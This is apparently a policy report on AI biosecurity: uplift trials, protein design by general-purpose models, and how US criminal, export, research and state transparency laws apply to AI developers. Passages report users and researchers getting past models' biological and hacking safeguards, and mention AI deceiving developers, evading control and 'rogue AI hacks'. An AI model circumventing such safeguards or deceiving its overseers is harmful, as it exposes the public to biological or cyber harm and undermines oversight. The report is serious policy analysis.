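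The choice of comparison group can change what a trial measures. Reflection, an AI developer, ran a small trial of its Beam model in which the novices in the comparison group used Kimi K3, a rival model, to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this comparison to estimate Beam's marginal risk. If Kimi K3 were itself dangerous, Beam could match it and appear to add no risk. Reflection acknowledges that the trial was not statistically significant, covered one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. It has started laboratory trials for more capable models.

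### Why the screen and the laboratory differ

Experts write exam questions in technical language. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up question to ask or recognise a bad answer, and their participants' experience supports this. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI made their first requests for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right materials.

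Another possible reason is that participants used the models poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, though heavier use of AI did not predict success in cell culture. A skilled user might have got much more out of the same models, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

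Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues think people with some university training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. They recommend reporting uplift separately for each group. A state laboratory might gain little in relative terms and still become more dangerous, since it has the staff and equipment to use any help it gets.

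### Testing first for pandemic capabilities

No one can test a model for every kind of biological harm. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues propose starting with capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent able to cause a pandemic in people, or a similar event in animals or plants. A toxin can kill many people, but it does not spread from one person to another, which limits the harm. Developers would test for the pandemic-related capabilities before release, while they could still restrict access or change the model.

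Pannu and colleagues want tests to look for capabilities instead of checking a model against a list of pathogens. Biosecurity law has often relied on such lists because they make it easy to tell what is covered. They work well for controlling access to physical samples, but a model might help give a dangerous property to an organism that is on no list. The proposal's categories come from existing US policy on high-risk research, which is based on how an experiment could affect a pathogen's ability to spread or cause disease. Pannu and colleagues considered only one of their example AI capabilities fully realised and scientifically validated when they wrote.

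They accept that this departs from ordinary laboratory safety, which focuses more on common accidents than on rare disasters. Another drawback is that capability tests require judgement. A regulator can easily check whether a pathogen is on a list, but two competent scientists may disagree about whether a model makes a virus meaningfully easier to modify. The proposal's advantage is that it would leave most biological research alone.

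### When a general-purpose model designs proteins

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model could do work that scientists had usually left to biological AI tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the models designed protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI said 11% of the designs bound to targets (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*). A protein that binds to a chosen target can be the starting point for a drug. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

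Anthropic had taken a different approach with Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Those models installed and ran open-source protein-design tools themselves, in campaigns lasting one or two days, with no human making design decisions. Two independent laboratories made the proteins and found that 354 of 1,320 (27%) bound to their targets. Both companies' general-purpose models reached the same kind of result, but with different targets and methods, so the rates don't show which model is better.

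This is a problem for rules that depend on how a developer trained a model. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025. That requirement would not have covered GPT-6 even if it had remained in force, because OpenAI did not train the model primarily on biological sequences. Conversely, a rule limited to general-purpose models can miss specialized tools, as the EU's difficulty with AlphaFold shows. Such a rule could cover Claude but not the tools Claude was running, which anyone can use without Claude. The capability tests that Pannu and colleagues propose would apply to all of these systems.

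None of these proteins was a weapon. Chan and colleagues point out that designing a working protein, generating a whole genome and producing an organism with dangerous properties are separate achievements. Doing the design work inside a chat model also has a small safety advantage, because the developer can see the request and refuse it.

### What outsiders can see

Companies publish a fair amount about their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-sciences research, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations. They include laboratory troubleshooting, predictions of protein function and a test on how coronaviruses enter cells. For an earlier version, OpenAI briefly explained what each test measured. Legislators can learn which tests the company chose from such documents, but they would need an expert to judge whether those were the right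 ones. Checking the answers usually requires access to questions that the testers keep private.

Some of this secrecy is justified. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of the tests early. Details of a dangerous answer could also help an attacker. Before releasing their results, Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing them. Anthropic may leave sensitive material out of the public version of a Risk Report. But a company can also cite security to leave out something embarrassing, and readers of the public version may be unable to tell.

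Outside evaluators can see more if the company gives them more access. OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous biological requests so that SecureBio could examine GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. SecureBio then published a report, which gives legislators a second opinion on what the model can do. But a test with the filters off cannot show how well the filters work. METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report examined the company's reasoning in more depth, but it covered automated research, not biology.

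Governments also run their own tests. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate leading models, with chemical and biological capabilities among its priorities, and the United States created a similar institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave the US institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes published joint reports on one model from each company, and both reports covered biology. In an October 2024 memorandum, the White House told the Defense Department to advance classified evaluations of biological threats from AI. Officials with clearance may learn a great deal from classified work, but they cannot discuss it in an open debate on a bill.

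An agreement between a company and an agency does not by itself entitle a legislator to the test results. Members of Congress can ask for a briefing, and a committee can subpoena documents, but it helps to know which documents exist. For example, the contractor platforms ran without biological filters for 11 months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap, so no legislator could have known to ask about it.

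### Whether the evidence justifies new rules

Zhang and colleagues think the evidence already justifies action. They want developers and governments either to show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or to add much stronger safeguards before releasing them widely. This would place the burden of proof on those who release a model. The proposal is somewhat persuasive because a laboratory trial can take longer than the time between model releases.

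The laboratory trial is the first reason for caution. Dangerous information has long been available, but using it still requires people to keep cells alive, handle tiny volumes of liquid and find out why an experiment failed. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists mainly in digital tasks and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier. If they are right, rules focused on what a chatbot can say may do less good than controls on DNA orders and laboratories.

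Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis which argues that researchers have overstated the practical barrier, and that current models can guide a user accurately through a sensitive virology procedure. The trial gives this view some support. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which the trial's researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The novices did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because the models gave them wrong information, a problem that better models could fix even if the novices' laboratory skills did not improve.

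Automation may weaken the barrier further. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, the model designed experiments on making proteins outside living cells, and the laboratory ran them and returned the results for the next round. The work was harmless, and an attacker would need their own equipment or a cloud laboratory that did not screen requests.

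How much this disagreement matters depends on the rule. A rule that requires developers to test their models and report the results needs only a reasonable suspicion of danger, since its purpose is to find out more. A rule that forbids a release would need stronger evidence. The 153-person trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show that the models companies are releasing now are dangerous, or that they are safe.

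## Why company safeguards have no direct basis in national biosecurity law

US biosecurity law does not require an AI developer to test a model for biological risk, filter its answers or keep the filters switched on. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. Congress has not enacted broad powers to regulate AI either, though several narrower laws might still apply to AI developers.

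Suppose a user asks a company's chat model for help making a dangerous virus, the safeguards fail, and the model gives useful instructions. No pathogen, DNA or equipment changes hands, and the user has not yet hurt anyone. The user may be on the way to committing a very serious crime, but the company's legal position is much less clear.

### The criminal ban on biological weapons

The main criminal ban is in the US Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022). Congress passed it in 1990 to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention. It punishes anyone who knowingly makes, acquires, transfers or keeps a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. A page of instructions is not an agent, toxin or delivery system. The ban also covers knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization", but the user in this case is one person acting alone. Prosecutors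 could instead use the general aiding and abetting law, which covers help given to anyone who commits a federal crime.

A lesser-known offence fits better. In 1999, after bomb recipes had spread online following the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Congress made it a crime, in some circumstances, to teach people how to make certain weapons or to distribute information about making them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains that this law, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, applies to companies as well as individuals, and to biological weapons as well as bombs. The Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) describes a separate offence of giving material support to terrorist crimes, which include biological weapons offences.

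| Offence | Conduct | What the accused must know or intend | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Making, acquiring, transferring or keeping an agent, toxin or delivery system | Acts knowingly, for use as a weapon | Life |
| Unjustified possession | Keeping a type or quantity of agent with no reasonable peaceful purpose | Knows they possess it | 10 years |
| Teaching weapon-making | Teaching or distributing information on making or using a weapon | Intends a violent federal crime, or knows the recipient intends one | 20 years |
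| Material support | Providing support or resources for a listed terrorist crime | Knows or intends that the support is for such a crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |

A developer with millions of customers does not know what a particular customer is planning, and its attempts to block dangerous requests are good evidence that it did not intend to help with an attack. Even if the customer typed out a plan to attack people before asking for instructions, a prosecutor would have to show that the company knew about the plan, and it is doubtful that a company "knows" everything its customers type. The prosecutor would have a much stronger case if an employee had read the conversation and then left the account open.

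This gives companies a slightly perverse incentive not to monitor their users, since monitoring makes them more likely to acquire guilty knowledge. Courts can treat deliberate blindness, but not mere carelessness, as knowledge. If a contractor had obtained dangerous help while Anthropic's filters and monitoring were switched off, the company would probably not have known, and so would probably have committed none of these offences.

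The harmful-purpose requirement also protects users, because evading a company's filter without such a purpose is not a biological weapons offence. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some working scientists had got around its biological safeguards, including blocks on access from certain parts of the world. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

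### The select agent rules

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use and transfer listed pathogens and toxins. A related criminal law bars certain people, including those convicted of serious crimes, from possessing or shipping listed agents. Violators face up to ten years in prison.

These rules do not apply to the developer in the example, which has no pathogen and never will. If the user obtained a listed agent, the rules would apply to the user and the supplier. An AI company that keeps no samples of listed agents does not need to register, however dangerous the instructions it writes.

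### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its rules come closer to covering the example because they apply to services and information as well as objects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* prohibits American people and companies from performing, without a licence, any service that they know may assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. For most of these rules, BIS defines knowledge to include "reason to know", which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. A general awareness that some unknown customer might be dangerous is probably not enough, because that standard would make it risky even to sell a microbiology textbook.

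Under a bolder theory, the model's answer is an export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the rules define controlled technology by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The developer would probably be the exporter, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict (the government need not prove fault), so a company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model.

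The Law Reform Institute tested the idea by asking models from four leading US developers ordinary questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military technical data in at least one category. The testers did not disclose the categories, so it is unclear whether biology was among them. They also did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

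Export rules exclude published information, so they would not cover many answers that repeat textbooks and papers. Just Security argues that a model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, and that a private answer to one person is not a publication. Even if a model's answers can be exports, the rules make little sense for biosecurity, because an answer to a US citizen in Ohio is not an export, although a virus made with it would be just as dangerous.

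On 12 June 2026, Commerce went further and told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The reported concern was that researchers had found a way past safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, and biology was not the stated reason.

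The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order was legally novel. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The theory that a model's outputs are exports avoids some of this difficulty, because the model's answer is then the technology that crosses the border.

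Commerce eased the order for certain trusted partners on 26 June. It wrote in its letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic announced that the US had lifted the remaining restrictions (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

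The government could try something similar for biology. Under the export rule on services, BIS can notify a particular company that it needs a licence because its activity "could involve" support for biological weapons. Because the rule covers services as well as exported items, the objection that remote access is not an export might be weaker. But the notice would restrict only a company that worried the government, and other developers could continue as before.

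Export law applies even less to open-weight models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a January 2025 rule would have controlled the parameters of the most advanced closed models but excluded published ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

### Executive Order 14292 and the July 2026 research policy

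Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and some of it makes pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order directed agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new oversight policy within 120 days. The policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

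The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, weakening the effect of a vaccine, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If an experiment only has the potential to produce such an outcome, an independent federal panel must review it before the government funds it. The policy also bans federal funding for life-sciences research in countries of concern and restricts it in countries with weak oversight.

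The policy's treatment of AI depends on whether anyone plans to make the organism. Suppose a university team with a federal grant uses an AI model to design a more transmissible virus. The policy does not prohibit the computer work, even if the result is a new biological agent, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. If the same team proposes to build the virus in a laboratory, the policy applies. The White House science office will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives that group no power over developers.

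The policy applies to scientists who receive or seek federal life-sciences funding, institutions that receive it, and agencies that award it. An institution that receives this funding must also check its privately funded life-sciences research and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work to its main funding agency every year. Companies count as institutions, so a drug company with a federal life-sciences grant must comply. An AI developer with such a grant would have to as well, though the policy would not prohibit its purely computational work. Organisations without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures, but not doing so may count against them if they later apply for funding.

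The penalties are considerable for anyone who depends on grants, because an agency can revoke current funding and bar an institution from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also accept that their compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so a false assurance about research could lead to a fraud case as well as a lost grant.

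The US Government acknowledges in a footnote to the policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require further legislation. The 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, with a legislative proposal for any missing powers. That deadline passed in November 2025, and the July 2026 policy still left the question for a working group to explore. Even a statute that extended the policy to private laboratories would not cover the developer in the example if it kept the exemption for computational work.

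The November 2026 policy on DNA screening does not fill the gap either, since its duties fall on suppliers and their customers.

### Lists of pathogens and filters for meaning

The select agent rules list organisms and toxins, and export rules depend on technical categories, destinations and recipients. A company's filter has only text to assess, so it estimates how dangerous the content is and what the person seems to want.

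Screening by the select agent list and screening by risk can lead to opposite decisions. A sensible filter would allow a historian's question about the 2001 anthrax letters, even though the question concerns a listed agent. It would block a request for help making an unlisted animal virus spread between people. A developer that just blocked every listed name would frustrate historians and doctors and miss some of the worst requests.

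Palmer, Potter and colleagues argue in *Biosecure-LLM Framework* that the mismatch between safeguards and the law creates a problem for auditors. Current safeguards look for signs of harmful intent, and a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Because nobody can trace a refusal to a particular rule, it is poor evidence that a company has complied with one. The paper proposes a separate layer between the user and the model that would compare requests and answers with official control lists and record which rule led to each decision. An independent body would run this layer, because a developer has a commercial reason to relax its own restrictions.

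The proposal would make decisions easier to check, but a layer based only on lists would miss the unlisted virus. Palmer and colleagues avoid this by having the system also assess how specific and practical an answer is, but this brings back much of the judgement that makes current filters hard to audit. Handing control to an outside body would also require the developer's consent or a new law.

Export classification is even harder for a machine. Just Security points out that an expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and that the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a user can fake. The expert must also check whether the information has already been published.

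*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the July 2026 research policy as a shift from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. This is closer to how a good filter works, and to the capability tests that Pannu and colleagues recommend for AI models. But the policy relies on committees of scientists, and the federal panel has about 90 days to consider a proposal, while a filter has to work as the model generates its answer. The policy's seven outcomes could help a developer decide what to block, but the policy does not require or recommend that developers use them.

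### What the weapons treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention requires member states to prohibit biological weapons within their territory, and the United States did so through the criminal ban. The treaty therefore adds little to the case against the developer, because an American court would apply the statute, which requires a physical agent and a knowing act. The convention also has no inspectorate that could visit a laboratory or an AI company. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

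Chemical weapons have a much stronger international body. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and a system for verifying their compliance. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects its work. But Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, points out that the organisation cannot make a private company submit its model evaluations for review, disclose red-teaming results or consult it before releasing a model. A similar inspectorate for biology would have the same limitation unless its member states gave it powers over AI developers.

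Sofi wants developers to submit their weapons-related evaluations to an expert outside body and to set up permanent channels with the chemical weapons organisation. Those channels could begin voluntarily, and the organisation already wants to work with AI companies. Compulsory disclosure would need national legislation, either on its own or to implement a treaty.

### Whether a broken promise could be unlawful

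Even if biosecurity law does not require safeguards, a company that has promised them might face consequences under ordinary law for breaking its word.

Consumer-protection law is the most direct route to enforcing a company's voluntary safety promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and since the late 1990s it has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It could apply the same reasoning to a safety framework. For example, a company would be making a false statement if it advertised that biological filters protected all its services when some had none. The FTC would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Its usual remedy is an order about future conduct, often lasting 20 years, and breaking that order can lead to fines. Such an order could make a voluntary promise binding, but only on the company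 that broke it.

A misleading statement must matter to consumers' decisions, which is difficult to show for biosecurity safeguards. Someone who pays for a chatbot to improve their emails probably did not choose it for its bioweapon filters, though a hospital or university might care about them. The wording of safety frameworks also protects companies, because missing a non-binding goal is not the same as lying about it. A company can also change a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its implied promise to pause. Claims about safeguards already in place carry more legal risk than plans, so companies may choose to say less about them. Transparency laws can counter this by making publication compulsory.

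Negligence law protects people who have never dealt with the company. An injured person would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by taking less care than a reasonable developer would. Nobody in the example can sue for damages, because no injury has occurred. If the user later carried out an attack, the victims could cite a dozen companies' safety frameworks as evidence of what reasonable developers do.

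However, following common practice does not guarantee that a company will avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could therefore lose a lawsuit even if its filters were as good as everyone else's. A jury might also hear that the company had fallen short of its own stricter policy, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep that policy vague.

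The victims would still have to prove uplift, meaning that the model's answer made a difference. The company would argue that the attacker could have used a textbook or a rival's model, and that the attacker's crime was the real cause. Both sides could cite the trials with novices. A pandemic could also cause far more damage than any company could pay for, so the fear of being sued is too weak an incentive to prevent one.

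In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), an appeals court held that the constitutional protection of free speech did not cover a manual on contract killing, so its publisher could be held responsible. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, the publisher had conceded that it intended to attract and help criminals and knew they would use the book. An AI developer would deny both and offer its safety framework as evidence.

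Contracts are the remaining possibility. The terms that users accept mostly restrict the users themselves, and the people an attack would harm are not parties to them. A large customer could negotiate a promise that the developer will keep certain safeguards running, but it could also agree to drop the promise in return for a discount. The government would be the most useful customer because it could require AI suppliers to certify that their biological safeguards were working and make the certification material to payment, as Executive Order 14292 does for research grants. A false certificate could then lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which allows whistleblowers to sue on the government's behalf. Such a term would bind only companies that wanted government business, but several frontier developers want it.

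### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits Congress's power to control what a model tells people. When senators first proposed a ban on teaching bomb-making, House and Senate negotiators removed it from three successive bills, partly over free speech concerns. In 1997 the Justice Department advised that the government generally cannot punish people for sharing true, lawfully obtained information, even if using it would be dangerous. The government can punish speech that is part of a crime, such as coaching a particular person to commit one.

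Congress wrote the final version of the teaching offence around that distinction, so the teacher must intend a crime or know that the recipient intends one. This requirement helps the law survive a constitutional challenge, but it also means the offence does not cover the AI developer.

A law that barred models from generating text about certain areas of biology would restrict speech because of its content, and courts require such laws to serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary. Preventing a pandemic is certainly a compelling purpose, but it would be harder to write a rule that blocked dangerous answers without also blocking lectures and journal articles. The older cases concern people and publishers, and do not settle whether a model's answer counts as anyone's speech. Congress would probably have more freedom to require tests, protection for model weights or checks on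 customers, because these rules govern how a company conducts its business.

### The case that existing law is enough

A defender of the present arrangement could argue that anyone who builds a biological weapon already risks life in prison, and that police can act before an attack because attempts and conspiracies are also crimes. A company that knowingly helped could be prosecuted for teaching weapon-making or supporting terrorism, and export rules cover some companies that only had reason to know they were helping. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department took two leading models offline worldwide. A careless developer also risks ruinous lawsuits if its model contributes to a disaster.

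The defender could add that if laboratory skill is still the main obstacle, a statute about chatbots would burden honest scientists for little gain. The statute might also lock in today's methods, since Congress rarely amends a law as quickly as Anthropic replaced its own fixed tests.

This is a good argument against a badly written statute, and it shows that some law already applies to developers. It is weaker on prevention. A prison sentence may not deter somebody planning mass murder, and a negligence claim comes after people have been hurt. The Commerce letter depended on one official's decision and a disputed reading of the law. Liability for knowingly helping a terrorist or for causing a disaster does not reach a company that is careless but has so far been lucky. None of the biosecurity laws described here required Anthropic to run biological filters on its contractor platforms.

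## Laws that require AI developers to publish and follow safety frameworks

Since January 2026, some companies' promises about biology have had legal force, because transparency laws allow a state to sue a large developer that doesn't follow its published safety framework. California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

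*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that legislating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards, but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and future lawmakers can use. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three state laws "a de facto national compliance standard" because developers will offer the same models across the country.

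### Which companies and which disasters count

The three laws share most of their wording. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A large frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York originally defined large developers by computing power but later adopted California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

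Only large developers have to publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses apply only to large ones. A start-up with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue would face no fine under those clauses for ignoring its duties. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

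These laws cover biological weapons in their definition of catastrophic risk. They define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must contribute by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

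The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion resembles the question of uplift, but how it applies is open to dispute. A company could argue that every fact in a dangerous answer came from some journal, and the state could reply that nobody had published those facts together as usable guidance. The laws also do not define "expert-level assistance", and the trials with novices show that it is difficult to measure.

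Biological AI tools are almost certainly outside all three laws. To be covered, a model must have a general design and be trained on broad data, using more computation than the threshold. The protein model ESM3 used about 10²⁴ operations in training, one-hundredth of the threshold.

### What developers must publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, but must comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers the same subjects but requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them, which gives the state a better basis for rejecting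 a vague framework.

A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The public doesn't see these summaries. Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

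All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define narrowly. The term covers theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

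| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
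| Disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's final law is much weaker than earlier versions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.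 New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which Illinois copied. The law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that deadline as considerably shorter than California's.

Illinois added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must know about frontier-model safety and have no financial interest in the developer. They can see unredacted documents, and the developer may not make their payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

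Only the state attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California has no such express bar and separately lets employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks sue over retaliation. These employees may go to the attorney general if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule.

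### When a company weakens a biological safeguard

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework that a classifier will check every conversation for dangerous biology and block bad answers as they appear. Customers complain that the classifier keeps blocking their homework, so the company changes the framework to have it read conversations only after they end. The company can still ban a dangerous user, but only after that user has received the answer.

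California's law allows a company to drop a filter and rely on monitoring instead. If the change is material, as this one surely is, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't have to warn anyone beforehand or ask permission. The law sets no standard for the justification, so it would probably be enough for the company to say, truthfully, that customers found the filter annoying and that it thinks monitoring is sufficient.

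The timing is less clear. A company could adopt the new framework on 1 March, switch off the blocking that day and publish the change on 30 March. For most of the month, the framework on its website would still include a safeguard that no longer existed. The company could point to the 30-day period, but the attorney general could argue that leaving the old version online was a misleading statement about how the company was following its framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise publishing first.

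The change would not necessarily require a new transparency report. A company must publish one when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and a classifier is a separate system. At the next major release, the company would have to summarise its risk assessments and the steps it had taken to follow the new framework.

California's attorney general could sue if the company published nothing, gave a false reason or broke its new promise. None of these grounds concerns whether the safeguard is too weak. The state's best argument against a weak safeguard would be that a framework with almost no biological safeguards did not really describe how the company applied "mitigations". That argument might work against such a framework, but not against one that replaced blocking with monitoring.

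In New York the company would have the same 30 days but would need to describe the new arrangement in more detail. The state's new AI office can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. For example, the office might require companies to send it their revised frameworks directly. A rule requiring real-time biological filters would be much harder to justify, because the Act contains no minimum safeguard for such a rule to implement.

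Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. After that, an auditor would check whether the company was following the new version of its framework and had adequate internal controls. If the company had switched off even the after-the-fact monitoring, the auditor should notice and would have to report the breach. But the company could pass its audit with a weaker safeguard than it had the year before, as long as the monitoring worked as promised.

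The laws make the change visible, so customers, journalists and legislators can complain about it. They also stop a company from quietly abandoning a promise. But a company can avoid trouble by promising less in the first place. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small for a large developer, since it is at most 0.2% of the revenue that puts a company in that category.

### Enforcement and what the laws miss

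SB 53 has been in force for 11 months, and California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case under it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was about hacking ability, but commitments on biological risk could be just as ambiguous. Companies write the frameworks that the state must enforce against them, so they benefit from vague wording.

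The reporting duty has already failed to cover serious incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Most of the law's definitions of an incident require injury or enormous damage.

Anthropic's contractor platforms had no biological filters for 11 months, roughly the last three of them after SB 53 took effect. The company probably would not have had to report this either, because nobody is known to have been harmed and the models had not deceived the company. The platforms may not even count as a deployment, because the law excludes access given to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The state might have had a case if Anthropic's legally required framework had promised filters on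 those platforms, but the law excuses mistaken statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The public learned about the gap from a Risk Report that Anthropic publishes under its voluntary policy.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office will anonymise and combine the information, and the underlying reports are exempt from public records requests. New York's first such report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Legislators may therefore learn how many incidents companies reported but not which company's safeguards failed.

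### Why Anthropic keeps two documents

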